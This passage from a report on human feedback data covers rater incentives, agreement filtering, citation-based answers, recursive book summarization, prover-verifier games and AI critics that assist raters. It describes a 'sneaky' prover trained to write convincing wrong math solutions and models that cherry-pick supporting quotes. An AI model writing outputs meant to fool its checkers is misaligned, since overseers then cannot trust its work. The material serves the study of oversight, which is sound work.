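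The descriptions let the researchers create extra training data. If someone chose a mushroom for its colour and didn't mention weight, the choice should stay the same when the two mushrooms swap weights. Each swap adds a comparison that teaches the reward model to ignore weight. With the descriptions and feature questions together, the reward model became accurate after fewer comparisons, especially when only one or a few features mattered.

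People who judged every feature took longer than those who only picked a mushroom, and found the work harder and more frustrating. Those who also described the important features did not report more frustration or take significantly longer than the people who only picked. This is odd because, according to the paper, they answered the feature questions too. With only 12 people in each group, chance could explain the result.

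The method is harder to apply to text. Researchers can easily invent mushrooms of different weights, but they can't swap the accuracy of two essays without rewriting them. The participants also saw every feature at once, whereas a rater has to check whether an answer is accurate. Asking "which answer is more accurate?" gives the rater a reason to check but doesn't make checking faster.

### Paying raters to be careful

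Economists describe this situation with a principal-agent model, in which one party pays another for work whose quality it can't fully observe. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to preference data. The company sets the pay, and the rater then weighs the effort against the expected pay and decides how hard to work. Since the company can't see effort, it hides questions whose answers it already knows among the others. Raters get a basic wage, plus a bonus if they do well enough on those questions.

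The bonus has to be large if checking is slow. Suppose a tenth of the comparisons are hidden questions and the rater loses an amount L for each one they get wrong. If a check raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 100%, checking one comparison is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × L to the rater. A three-minute web search costs 60p at the rate used earlier, so checking pays only if L is more than £12. If the right answer also looks better, an unchecked choice might be right 90% of the time. The check then adds only ten percentage points, and L must be more than £60.

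This is a problem because the hidden questions that are best in other ways tend to have obvious answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend questions with very certain answers, so that the company doesn't penalize raters for an honest difference of opinion. They also want the questions to look like ordinary work. To find suitable questions, they pick the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

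Many of those pairs probably have a winner that anyone can see at a glance. Worse, a reward model that has learned to favor polish may rank a polished wrong answer first with high confidence. If that pair becomes a hidden question, the company will fine the raters who found the error. The researchers suggest having experts review the selection, which helps only if the experts do the full check.

In an experiment with 90 people, the researchers compared their realistic hidden questions with a common attention check, an item that tells the rater which option to select. People who got all the hidden questions right did better on the rest of the task than people who made a mistake, and the gap was bigger with the realistic questions. The realistic questions are therefore better at identifying careful raters, but this result doesn't show whether a bonus would make careless raters look things up.

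Hidden questions work only if raters can't spot them. Ziegler and colleagues reported that the contractor in OpenAI's 2019 project mixed in benchmark questions, which became distinguishable from the real ones as the model changed during training.

Raters also adapt to the test. Luck matters less in a longer test, but a rater who knows this can relax until their work is only just good enough to pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that uncertainty about who gets the bonus therefore shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n hidden questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a related model in *How Humans Help LLMs* to show that the company's loss from not seeing effort shrinks at the same rate with an all-or-nothing bonus, but in proportion to 1/n if pay rises steadily with measured quality. Four times as many monitored answers would cut the loss to a quarter with steadily rising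 pay, but only to a little under half with the all-or-nothing bonus.

Both papers mainly treat careless raters as choosing at random. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether each rater's choices are consistent with one another. This doesn't require known answers but, like other consistency checks, it misses raters who always take the same shortcut.

A company can reward raters for checking only where it can tell which of them were right. For a comparison of two summaries of a novel, someone has to read the novel first. By the earlier estimates, preparing 50 such questions on 50 novels would take eight hours each, or 400 hours, and cost $8,000 at $20 an hour. That is much less than the roughly $500,000 that Lambert gives for a modest data contract. The bigger difficulty is that every rater would also need eight hours per comparison, and the bonus would have to pay for that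 time.

Making a hard question takes less work if the collector plants an error in a sound answer, because the collector then knows where the error is without checking everything else. This gives raters a reason to look for the kinds of errors the collector thought to plant, but little reason to look for others.

### When raters agree because they all missed it

Without known answers, most projects fall back on agreement between raters. Suppose that everyone who notices an error picks the correct answer and everyone who misses it picks the other one. If raters notice the error with probability d, two raters agree with probability

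d² + (1 − d)²

Raters agree 82% of the time whether d is 0.9 or 0.1, but at 0.1 the answer they agree on is nearly always wrong. If a collector persuades raters to check more and so raises d from 0.1 to 0.5, agreement falls to 50%. Anyone who judges the project by agreement would conclude that the new procedure had made things worse.

Filtering for agreement can also discard the scores of raters who checked. Wang and colleagues kept the three scores for each pair that were closest together, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. They recognized that a wide spread could mean some raters had missed something important. If five people rate a pair and each has a 20% chance of noticing an error, one or two of them will notice it 61% of the time. The filter will discard their scores and keep three that agree on the wrong answer. In another 33% of cases, nobody notices the error. The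 three remaining scores agree in every case, but they are correct only 6% of the time.

HelpSteer3's agreement score of 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect, comes from data filtered in this way. The score is nearly the same for general raters, scientists and programmers. It would look much the same whether or not the specialists caught more errors, so expertise may still have made a difference.

Coyne considers agreement between raters a suitable measure of quality when they are judging facts, but not when they represent a varied public. Given the calculation above, it may also be unreliable for facts that are hard to check. Agreement with people who have done the full check is better evidence. On part of their data, Stiennon and colleagues found that a majority of three raters matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater, so some individual mistakes canceled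 out. But leaving out the raters with poor agreement didn't improve the reward model.

### Too little effort, or no opinion

Raters who contradict themselves may not have checked, or they may have had no settled opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the second cause gets too little attention. They found that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but either cause could explain this result.

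The researchers examined 44 cases in which the same person had given the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to people having no real opinion, since a routine greeting gives them little to have an opinion about. They attributed another 14 to opinions formed on the spot. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which can seem either balanced or evasive. Only four cases looked like confusion or careless reading, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the question.

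The categories depend heavily on the researchers' interpretation, since a rater clicking at random would also give "Hello" three different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks and were reliable on clear-cut items. That makes complete inattention unlikely, but raters can read carefully and still not look anything up.

A rater's lack of knowledge can also look like a lack of opinion. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a similar request in different words. The researchers treat this as a judgement based on surface wording. The scores may also differ because the rater didn't understand reactors and had to judge a technical request without help.

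The two causes need different remedies. More time, better pay and access to sources can help a rater who hasn't checked, but not one who has no view on a greeting. In that case, the collector would do better to drop the item or let raters say they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the pattern of answers. To tell the causes apart, a collector could return some items to the same raters with more time and the relevant sources. If their answers become more consistent, the problem was probably a lack of effort or knowledge.

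It's also unclear whether removing inconsistent raters makes the labels more accurate. The more consistent half rated content as more harmful, by 13 points on average. They may have recognized dangers the others missed, or the others may have been careless. Random scores average about 50, so careless raters would look lenient if most of the prompts deserved higher scores. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so collectors can't easily screen for it when hiring and would have to repeat some items during the work to detect it.

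## Training models to write answers that are easier to check

Better pay and clearer instructions give raters a reason to check answers, but they don't make checking faster. Developers can do that by changing what the model writes. Researchers have trained models to quote their evidence, to build a long summary out of short ones that a rater can check separately, and to explain their reasoning so that a weaker reader can follow it. All of these methods are meant to improve legibility, which is how easily a reader can tell whether an answer and its reasoning are correct.

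### Making the model find the evidence

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" by browsing the web. The model used text commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. It then wrote a paragraph-length answer from the quoted passages, with numbered citations.

Raters compared two answers, each shown with its quoted passages. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well the sources supported each claim, and then chose the more useful answer. They only had to judge whether a claim was common knowledge or a reliable reference supported it. They did not have to find out whether the claim was true, which the researchers thought would be "difficult and subjective".

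Raters took about ten minutes per comparison. Checking a claim took three minutes in the Japanese fact-checking study, and at that pace a rater doing independent research could have checked only three claims per comparison. But for most of the project, raters had to mark individual claims in only a tenth of comparisons, so we don't know how many they checked in the rest.

The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model trained on human comparisons of answers picked one. Raters preferred its answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time. For a comparison with the top-voted Reddit answers, the team removed WebGPT's citations and hired new raters, who were told to look up doubtful claims themselves. They preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. Displaying references can't explain that result, although many Reddit users put little effort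 into their answers.

DeepMind's GopherCite gives the rater less to read. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a 280-billion-parameter model to back each answer with a single quote. The software let the model quote only text that appeared in the source, so it could choose a bad quote but couldn't invent one. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

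The team also showed raters correct answers from an existing dataset, paired with evidence of varying quality:

| Evidence shown with a correct answer | Share that raters found plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| A passage chosen by human annotators | 83.5% |
| The Wikipedia sentence closest in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| The first sentence of the Wikipedia article | 19.1% |
| A random sentence from the article | 3.5% |

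These raters evidently read the quotes, unlike most of the chatbot users, who rarely hovered over a citation. GopherCite's own answers passed 80% of the time on these factual questions and 67% of the time on questions from "Explain Like I'm Five". When the model declined to answer the 30% of questions on which its reward model was least confident, these rates rose to over 90% and over 80%, respectively.

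### Why a supported answer can be false

GopherCite did much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% truthful when judged against the dataset's reference answers. At least 36.9% of the answers were therefore plausible and supported in the raters' view but not truthful.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers weren't literally true, so they hadn't simply missed the errors. They had been instructed to reject answers they knew to be false, but the training examples hadn't covered jokes, slogans or fiction.

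Requiring a quote also makes some true answers hard to give. Hardly anybody writes a page explaining that Red Bull does not cause wings to grow, so a model has nothing to quote when it denies this. But GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain, because there are articles debunking the myth that they use only 10%. Menick and colleagues give another example, the claim that no US president has been an AI researcher. To support it, a model would need to quote the occupations of every president, which don't fit in one short passage.

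A quote can also be accurate and relevant but unrepresentative. Suppose 5% of web pages contain a passage that seems to support a false claim. A model that can look through 64 pages chosen at random will find at least one such passage 96% of the time. The rater sees only the passage the model chose, and reading it more carefully won't reveal the pages that contradict the claim.

Nakano and colleagues warned that their training rewards this kind of cherry-picking, and they saw early signs of a related problem. They tested WebGPT on 60 questions they had written about conspiracy theories and misconceptions. It seemed to answer inaccurately more often when a question assumed the false belief, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?", than when the question was neutral or sceptical, though the sample was too small to be sure. In another test, WebGPT cited unreliable sources to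 say that people can make a wish come true by the power of thought.

WebGPT still did far better than GopherCite on TruthfulQA, giving true answers to 75% of the questions. This may be because OpenAI asked its raters to consider whether sources were trustworthy, while GopherCite's designers accepted whatever pages Google returned, but the models and tests also differed in other ways.

Menick and colleagues deliberately gave their reward model the selected quote but not the full document, so it had the same limited evidence as the raters. If the next sentence in the document contradicts the quote, neither the raters' judgments nor the reward model's scores will reflect that.

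### Citations that nobody has to check

Raters for WebGPT and GopherCite had instructions to judge whether the evidence supported the answer. Citations are now common in commercial chatbots, and developers can also learn from the votes of users without such instructions.

Miroyan and colleagues found that irrelevant citations predicted users' votes almost as well as supporting ones. If the relationship is causal and a developer trains a policy on these votes with τ at 0.1, a one-unit lead in supporting citations would multiply the odds of an answer by about 17, and the same lead in irrelevant citations by about 15. A page on roughly the right topic is much easier to find than one that supports the exact claim, so training would do little to encourage the model to look for the better page.

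With the number of citations held fixed, users also voted slightly more often for answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media, and slightly less often for answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too long and broad for the question, or out of date for news. A long article also takes longer to check, but we can't tell from the votes whether that mattered.

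Accurate citations save readers little effort if they are in the wrong places. When Ando and Harada had people choose which of two sentences should have a citation, they chose sentences containing numbers 61.9% of the time. Claude and GPT-5 came close to that rate, but Mistral Small chose such sentences only 48.0% of the time. After the researchers trained five models on people's choices using direct preference optimization, agreement with people improved by 9% to 12% for three models and fell slightly for the other two. This training could teach a model to put citations where readers want them, but it doesn't teach the model to find pages that support its claims.

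### Summarizing a book in pieces

Quotes can help a rater confirm the claims in a summary, but not find what the summary omits. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried to make book summaries checkable by raters who hadn't read the book.

A simple program first cuts the book into passages, and the model summarizes each one. The model then summarizes groups of those summaries, and so on until only one is left. The result is a tree with the book's text at the bottom and the final summary at the top. Raters compare two versions of a summary from anywhere in the tree, and judge them only against the text the model summarized at that step.

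The table shows what this would look like for a 90,000-word novel, using typical sizes from the paper and assuming a token is three-quarters of a word.

| What the model summarizes | Number of summaries | Text to read for one comparison | Maximum length of each summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages of the novel | 200 | 450 words | 96 words |
| Groups of 10 passage summaries | 20 | Up to 960 words | 144 words |
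| Groups of 6 or 7 of those summaries | 3 | Up to about 1,000 words | 288 words |
| The 3 remaining summaries | 1 | Up to 864 words | 288 words |

To compare two summaries of the whole book, a rater reads at most 864 words of earlier summaries instead of 90,000 words of the novel. At 250 words a minute, that takes about three and a half minutes instead of six hours. The real saving may have been bigger. OpenAI's raters took more than 12 hours on average to read a book, but only 10 to 15 minutes to read the text for one step and make three comparisons. (Raters also saw summaries of earlier parts of the book for context, which the table leaves out.)

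The method saves raters time because they check only a sample of steps from many books, and the model applies what it learns to the rest. Training only on the opening section of each book, about a twentieth of the text, worked about as well as training on the full tree. Checking the whole tree would not save any time. Reading one passage took raters about 2.5 minutes and comparing two summaries of it took another 1.5, so covering all 200 passages would take more than 13 hours.

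### Errors that pass every check

In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is inviting her to dance, but the model saw only a short passage and wrote that he was asking for "her hand in marriage".

A rater who has only that passage can't tell that the summary is wrong. The rater at the next level sees a marriage proposal in the text to be summarized, and might reasonably penalize a summary for omitting such an important event. Even if every rater checks carefully, none will detect the error, because nobody sees both the error and the evidence against it.

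Raters can miss omissions in the same way. A novel might show a character's growing resentment through dozens of small remarks, each too minor for a 96-word summary. The raters at the bottom would be right to prefer summaries that leave the remarks out, and the raters at the top would never learn about the theme. Clues in a mystery can be lost similarly, because they seem unimportant until the end.

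Mistakes also accumulate. If an important fact has a 90% chance of being kept at each of the four steps, it has only a 66% chance of reaching the final summary. Wu and colleagues found that summaries of whole books got lower scores than summaries at any single step. Raters also agreed less with one another when they worked from less coherent summaries.

To evaluate the final summaries, the team paid two people to read each of 40 popular books from 2020. These readers gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, and more than 15% a score of 5. On average, the summaries were much worse than those written by people. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency.

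The tree does make it easier to investigate a suspicious claim, because a reader can trace it from the final summary down through the earlier ones to the original passage. In the example above, this means reading at most about 3,300 words, which takes about 13 minutes. Tracing works less well for omissions, because there is no claim to start from.

Wu and colleagues wanted raters to judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower summaries only as an aid. One obstacle was that their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Current models can read far more, including the passages of up to 100,000 tokens in the *LongNovel* tests, so a rater could now ask a model to search the original text for evidence of a proposal.

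### Writing for a weaker checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, showed that training can make a model's solutions to math problems harder to check. They rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for getting the right answer to grade-school word problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's post about the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

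The team's remedy comes from a branch of computer science in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. They call a prover's solutions checkable if two conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** for every problem, the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

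Both conditions are necessary, because a verifier could avoid rejecting correct solutions by accepting everything, and it could be sound by rejecting everything. Real language models won't meet either condition perfectly, so the practical goal is a verifier that accepts most correct solutions and rarely accepts incorrect ones, even when the prover is trying to fool it.

Training proceeds in rounds:

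1. The verifier, a model with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but the labels come from known answers rather than human raters.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for *incorrect* solutions that convince the verifier.
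3. The prover's new solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so the verifier learns to resist tricks that worked before.

In the version that worked best, the reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for other attempts at the same problem. If the score is v above average, the prover gets +v when the solution suits its role and −v when it doesn't. Any solution with a below-average score gets −1, even a correct one from the helpful prover. The helpful prover therefore has to learn to write solutions that the small verifier can check.

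In OpenAI's example of the sneaky prover's progress, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 times 9 is 36, an error a reader can spot without looking at the question. By the third round, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 times 5 and the father's as 5 times 15, or 75. The arithmetic is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

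Training also made wrong answers more convincing in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. But in the prover-verifier game, the researchers know which answers are wrong and use them to improve the verifier.

The results depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover's. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that is too similar to it.

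### What people could check in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check. They gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgements. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, people judged its solutions as accurately as those the model wrote before training, although the trained model solved more problems. No human had rated the solutions for clarity during training.

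The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker. People became worse at judging its solutions in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot with only ten people. They judged the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

The helpful prover was also less accurate than the model trained only to get the right answer, a loss the researchers call the legibility tax. According to OpenAI, training for legibility raised accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone.

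Part of this loss in performance may come from the training setup. The same model wrote both the helpful and the sneaky solutions, and the researchers suspect that practising the sneaky ones made it worse at the helpful ones. The model also had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, but rough notes that help a model reach an answer may be useless to a reader.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating solving a problem from explaining the solution, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* develops this idea. One model learns to solve problems as accurately as possible. A second model, the translator, learns to rewrite those solutions in a form that a weaker model, the verifier, can check. The solver is then no longer under pressure to write clearly. But the rewritten solution may not describe how the solver reached its answer, and if the answer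 is wrong, the translator must either expose the error or make the answer look reasonable. Readers are protected from misleading rewrites only if the verifier used in training was good at catching them.

The bigger limitation is that the original experiment used a single set of grade-school word problems with known answers, which the researchers needed to train the verifier and reward both roles. When a developer has an answer key, a program can check the final answer without human raters. The method would help with the tasks in the rest of this report only if a model that learned to write clearly about word problems also wrote clearly about subjects like medical evidence. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on many subjects would have this effect, but they did not test it.

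### Do the comparisons get better?

Answers that are easier to check help readers even if they don't improve training. They improve training only if they lead raters to make better choices and the reward model learns from those choices, which none of these projects tested directly.

Nakano and colleagues say that references make raters agree more. Their raters agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, but there was no comparison group that rated the same answers without references. Higher agreement also wouldn't prove higher accuracy, since raters misled by the same cherry-picked quote will agree with each other.

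GopherCite provides better evidence that a reward model can learn from raters who check quotes. The raters judged whether the quote supported the answer. The model's first attempt at a factual question passed this test 50.4% of the time, and the rate rose to 80.0% when the reward model chose the best of 64 attempts. But an answer supported by a quote can still be false, as the results on TruthfulQA show.

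People who had read the books preferred summaries from the model trained on comparisons to those from a model trained only on human-written examples. This suggests that judging small steps improved the final summaries, although the preferred model had also trained on much more data. In a fairer test on short passages, Wu and colleagues found that training on 10,000 examples plus 10,000 comparisons worked better than training on 20,000 examples. They couldn't test their method against training on comparisons by people who had read whole books, because the time spent on about 100,000 labels would have been enough for at most 2,000 books.

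Kirchner and colleagues have the most direct evidence about accuracy, because they compared people's verdicts with known answers. However, people judged one solution at a time, and nobody trained a reward model on those verdicts.

Making one kind of error easier to find can also leave a model with more of another kind. Suppose quotes allow 80% of raters to notice an unsupported claim, but only 10% notice when a quote misrepresents the evidence. If the starting model makes each error 10% of the time and τ is 0.1, as in the earlier example of a polished error, training would almost eliminate unsupported claims, but the model would use a misleading quote in 96% of the cases where it could.

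## Helping raters with the checking

A model that chooses its own quotes can leave out whatever contradicts them. Developers can also give the rater a separate assistant, usually another AI model, to help check the answer.

Assistants can take over different parts of the check. A critic points out a possible flaw, so the rater can check that flaw instead of searching for one, as in Leike's example of bugs in a codebase. A search tool finds passages relevant to a claim, but the rater still has to read them. A code interpreter runs a program and shows what it does on the inputs tested. An assistant can also give just a verdict, which saves the most work, but the rater can't tell whether the verdict is right without doing the check.

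At the pay assumed earlier, a three-minute web search for one doubtful claim is worthwhile only if the chance of a decisive error is above 60%. If an assistant has already found the right passage, reading it might take 30 seconds, and the threshold falls to 10%.

In the earlier example, 20% of raters notice the error in a polished answer, and the correct but plain answer gets 44% of the votes. Suppose a critic points out the error half the time, and 90% of the raters who see its comment confirm it. The detection probability rises to

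0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.56

and the correct answer wins with 69%. Critics also raise false alarms. If the critic invents a flaw in the correct answer in a fifth of comparisons, and half of the raters who read about it believe it and pick the other answer, the correct answer's share drops to 62%.

A wrong verdict can do more damage. If the assistant misses the error and recommends the polished answer, and 60% of raters follow its advice, the correct answer gets only 18% of the votes. Adding raters doesn't help, because they all see the same bad advice. Researchers call it over-reliance when people do worse with a mistaken assistant than they would have done alone.

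### Critics for summaries and code

OpenAI first tested critics on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model on human-written critiques of short summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Raters then had to list as many faults as they could in summaries of passages roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. Some raters also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

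Raters who saw the critiques listed about 50% more faults than raters without help. They found something wrong with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for the unaided raters. They also gave those summaries a lower average score, 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Most of the extra faults were minor, and the biggest increase was in reported omissions.

Raters might list more faults with help only because they accept complaints that sound right. To test this, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Raters found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the listed faults valid with help and 73% without, so help barely increased the share of false alarms. Raters took about as long with help as without.

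These raters were listing faults, whereas a reward model usually learns from choices between outputs. Saunders and colleagues had first tested whether critiques helped raters compare outputs, measuring accuracy against the combined verdict of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people improved accuracy. The model's critiques brought small gains that could have been due to chance, and the team dropped the design because it needed too much labelling. The combined verdict was also a poor standard for testing critiques, because a rater who used one to catch an error that all five people had missed would have appeared wrong.

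The model's critiques also left out some flaws it could detect. The researchers had it write two summaries and picked one, either by the model's own score for whether a summary was flawed or by how severe people found its critiques. Choosing by the score gave better summaries, and the gap remained in larger models. A rater who depends on critiques would miss the flaws they leave out.

OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that critiques code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, recorded what they had done, and then ranked critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could more easily tell a good critique from one that only sounded plausible.

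Contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data reviewed the same code for comparison. They had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

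The models also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs and raised more false alarms. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some. Their finished reviews were about as thorough as the model's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than reviews by people working alone. The researchers could adjust CriticGPT to make more or fewer claims, but did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

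They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

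The gap between 24% and 6% probably overstates how much the critiques improved people's judgement. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, which were more likely to be faulty. Some reviewers may also have accepted a complaint because it sounded expert. Showing reviewers plausible but false critiques of sound answers would help measure that effect.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

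Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured both the benefit of help and the harm from deferring to it. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. For each sentence, they treated the majority verdict of three specially trained fact-checkers as the correct answer.

In the first experiment, 475 crowd workers judged the sentences using their own online research. A single worker was right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict, from about five or six workers per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority in this experiment.)

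The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select word-for-word quotes, reason about each claim and give a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict from the correctly formatted runs. This verdict was right 87.7% of the time, and the share of those runs that gave it was used as the AI's confidence.

This confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences. The AI was right on 60.5% of them, while the workers' majority was right on 71.3%. Using the workers' verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be a little smaller on new sentences.

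The team then asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences on which it was less accurate than they were. They split workers into ten groups of about 72. Nine groups each saw a different selection of the AI's output, and the tenth worked without the AI. The table gives the accuracy of individual workers on the 280 sentences for three of the groups.

| What workers saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
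|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. With the reasoning and verdicts, workers gained about 15 points on the 60% of sentences where the AI was right and lost about 16 points on the 40% where it was wrong. The net gain was two or three points, which chance could explain. The search results and quotes produced the only statistically significant improvement of the nine kinds of help.

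A worker can adopt a verdict without reading the sources, and the reasoning makes the verdict more persuasive. The AI was wrong on two in five of these sentences, so its persuasiveness was often harmful. Workers had to draw their own conclusions from the quotes, which came word for word from web pages and could be accurate and useful even when the AI's conclusion was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest this explanation but couldn't confirm it, because they sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, not by the quality of its evidence.

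Workers over-relied on the assistant even though the instructions and on-screen labels warned them that it could make mistakes. The team also offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Among workers without help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, but workers who saw the reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

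Every kind of help made workers slower, and search results alone slowed them most. The researchers suspect that workers opened the linked pages more often when they saw quotes. So the evidence seems to have improved accuracy by getting workers to check more, not by making each check faster.

### Why the benefit faded

The team repeated the version with quotes with 264 people to get a reliable majority verdict. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combined with the AI's judgments on the rest, this brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

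Practice probably accounts for some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The lower figure came from the first experiment, and the later experiment was open to people who had already done the task. By the third round of experiments, individual workers without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Combining their majority verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3%, or 90.5% when workers were also given the quotes.

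On the 280 hard sentences, individuals without help now scored 74.1%, and those who saw the AI's full output, including its confidence, scored 70.0%. Experienced workers had presumably learned to find good evidence themselves, so the AI's search added little. Deferring to the AI also lowered accuracy more than before. A worker who always copied its verdict would have scored 60.5%, about 7 points below the average unaided worker in the second round and 14 points below in the third. The pool of workers was changing, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker workers dropping out.

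An assistant that helps new raters can therefore hinder experienced ones, and a developer who tests it only at the start of a project would miss this.

### Results on other tasks

Some of this success depended on the task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) applied the same approach to questions on subjects ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, and the majority vote of crowd workers was right on 49.9%. Sending selected questions to people raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain that the study was too small to distinguish from zero. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

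On the questions where the AI was least confident, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the improvement came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where people gained 17.4 points. Where the AI was wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but people did no worse than alone. The participants' comments and answers do show some undue deference, since they tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

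The team also had the AI split each question into smaller ones and pass the hardest to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages, lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science, and made no difference in detecting deception. For a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be acting deceptively, the model wrote questions about gardening and none about whether anything was suspicious. A rater could therefore have answered every question well without checking for deception.

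Help worked better in a study of default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant doesn't respond to a claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that reviewers caught most of the wrong recommendations and gained more from the correct ones than they lost from the wrong ones they followed.

Noticing a mistake doesn't always change the rating. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings when the AI's assessment contained a planted error, and 17% when it was correct. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn little from errors that the experts noticed but didn't act on.

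### AI judges with search and code

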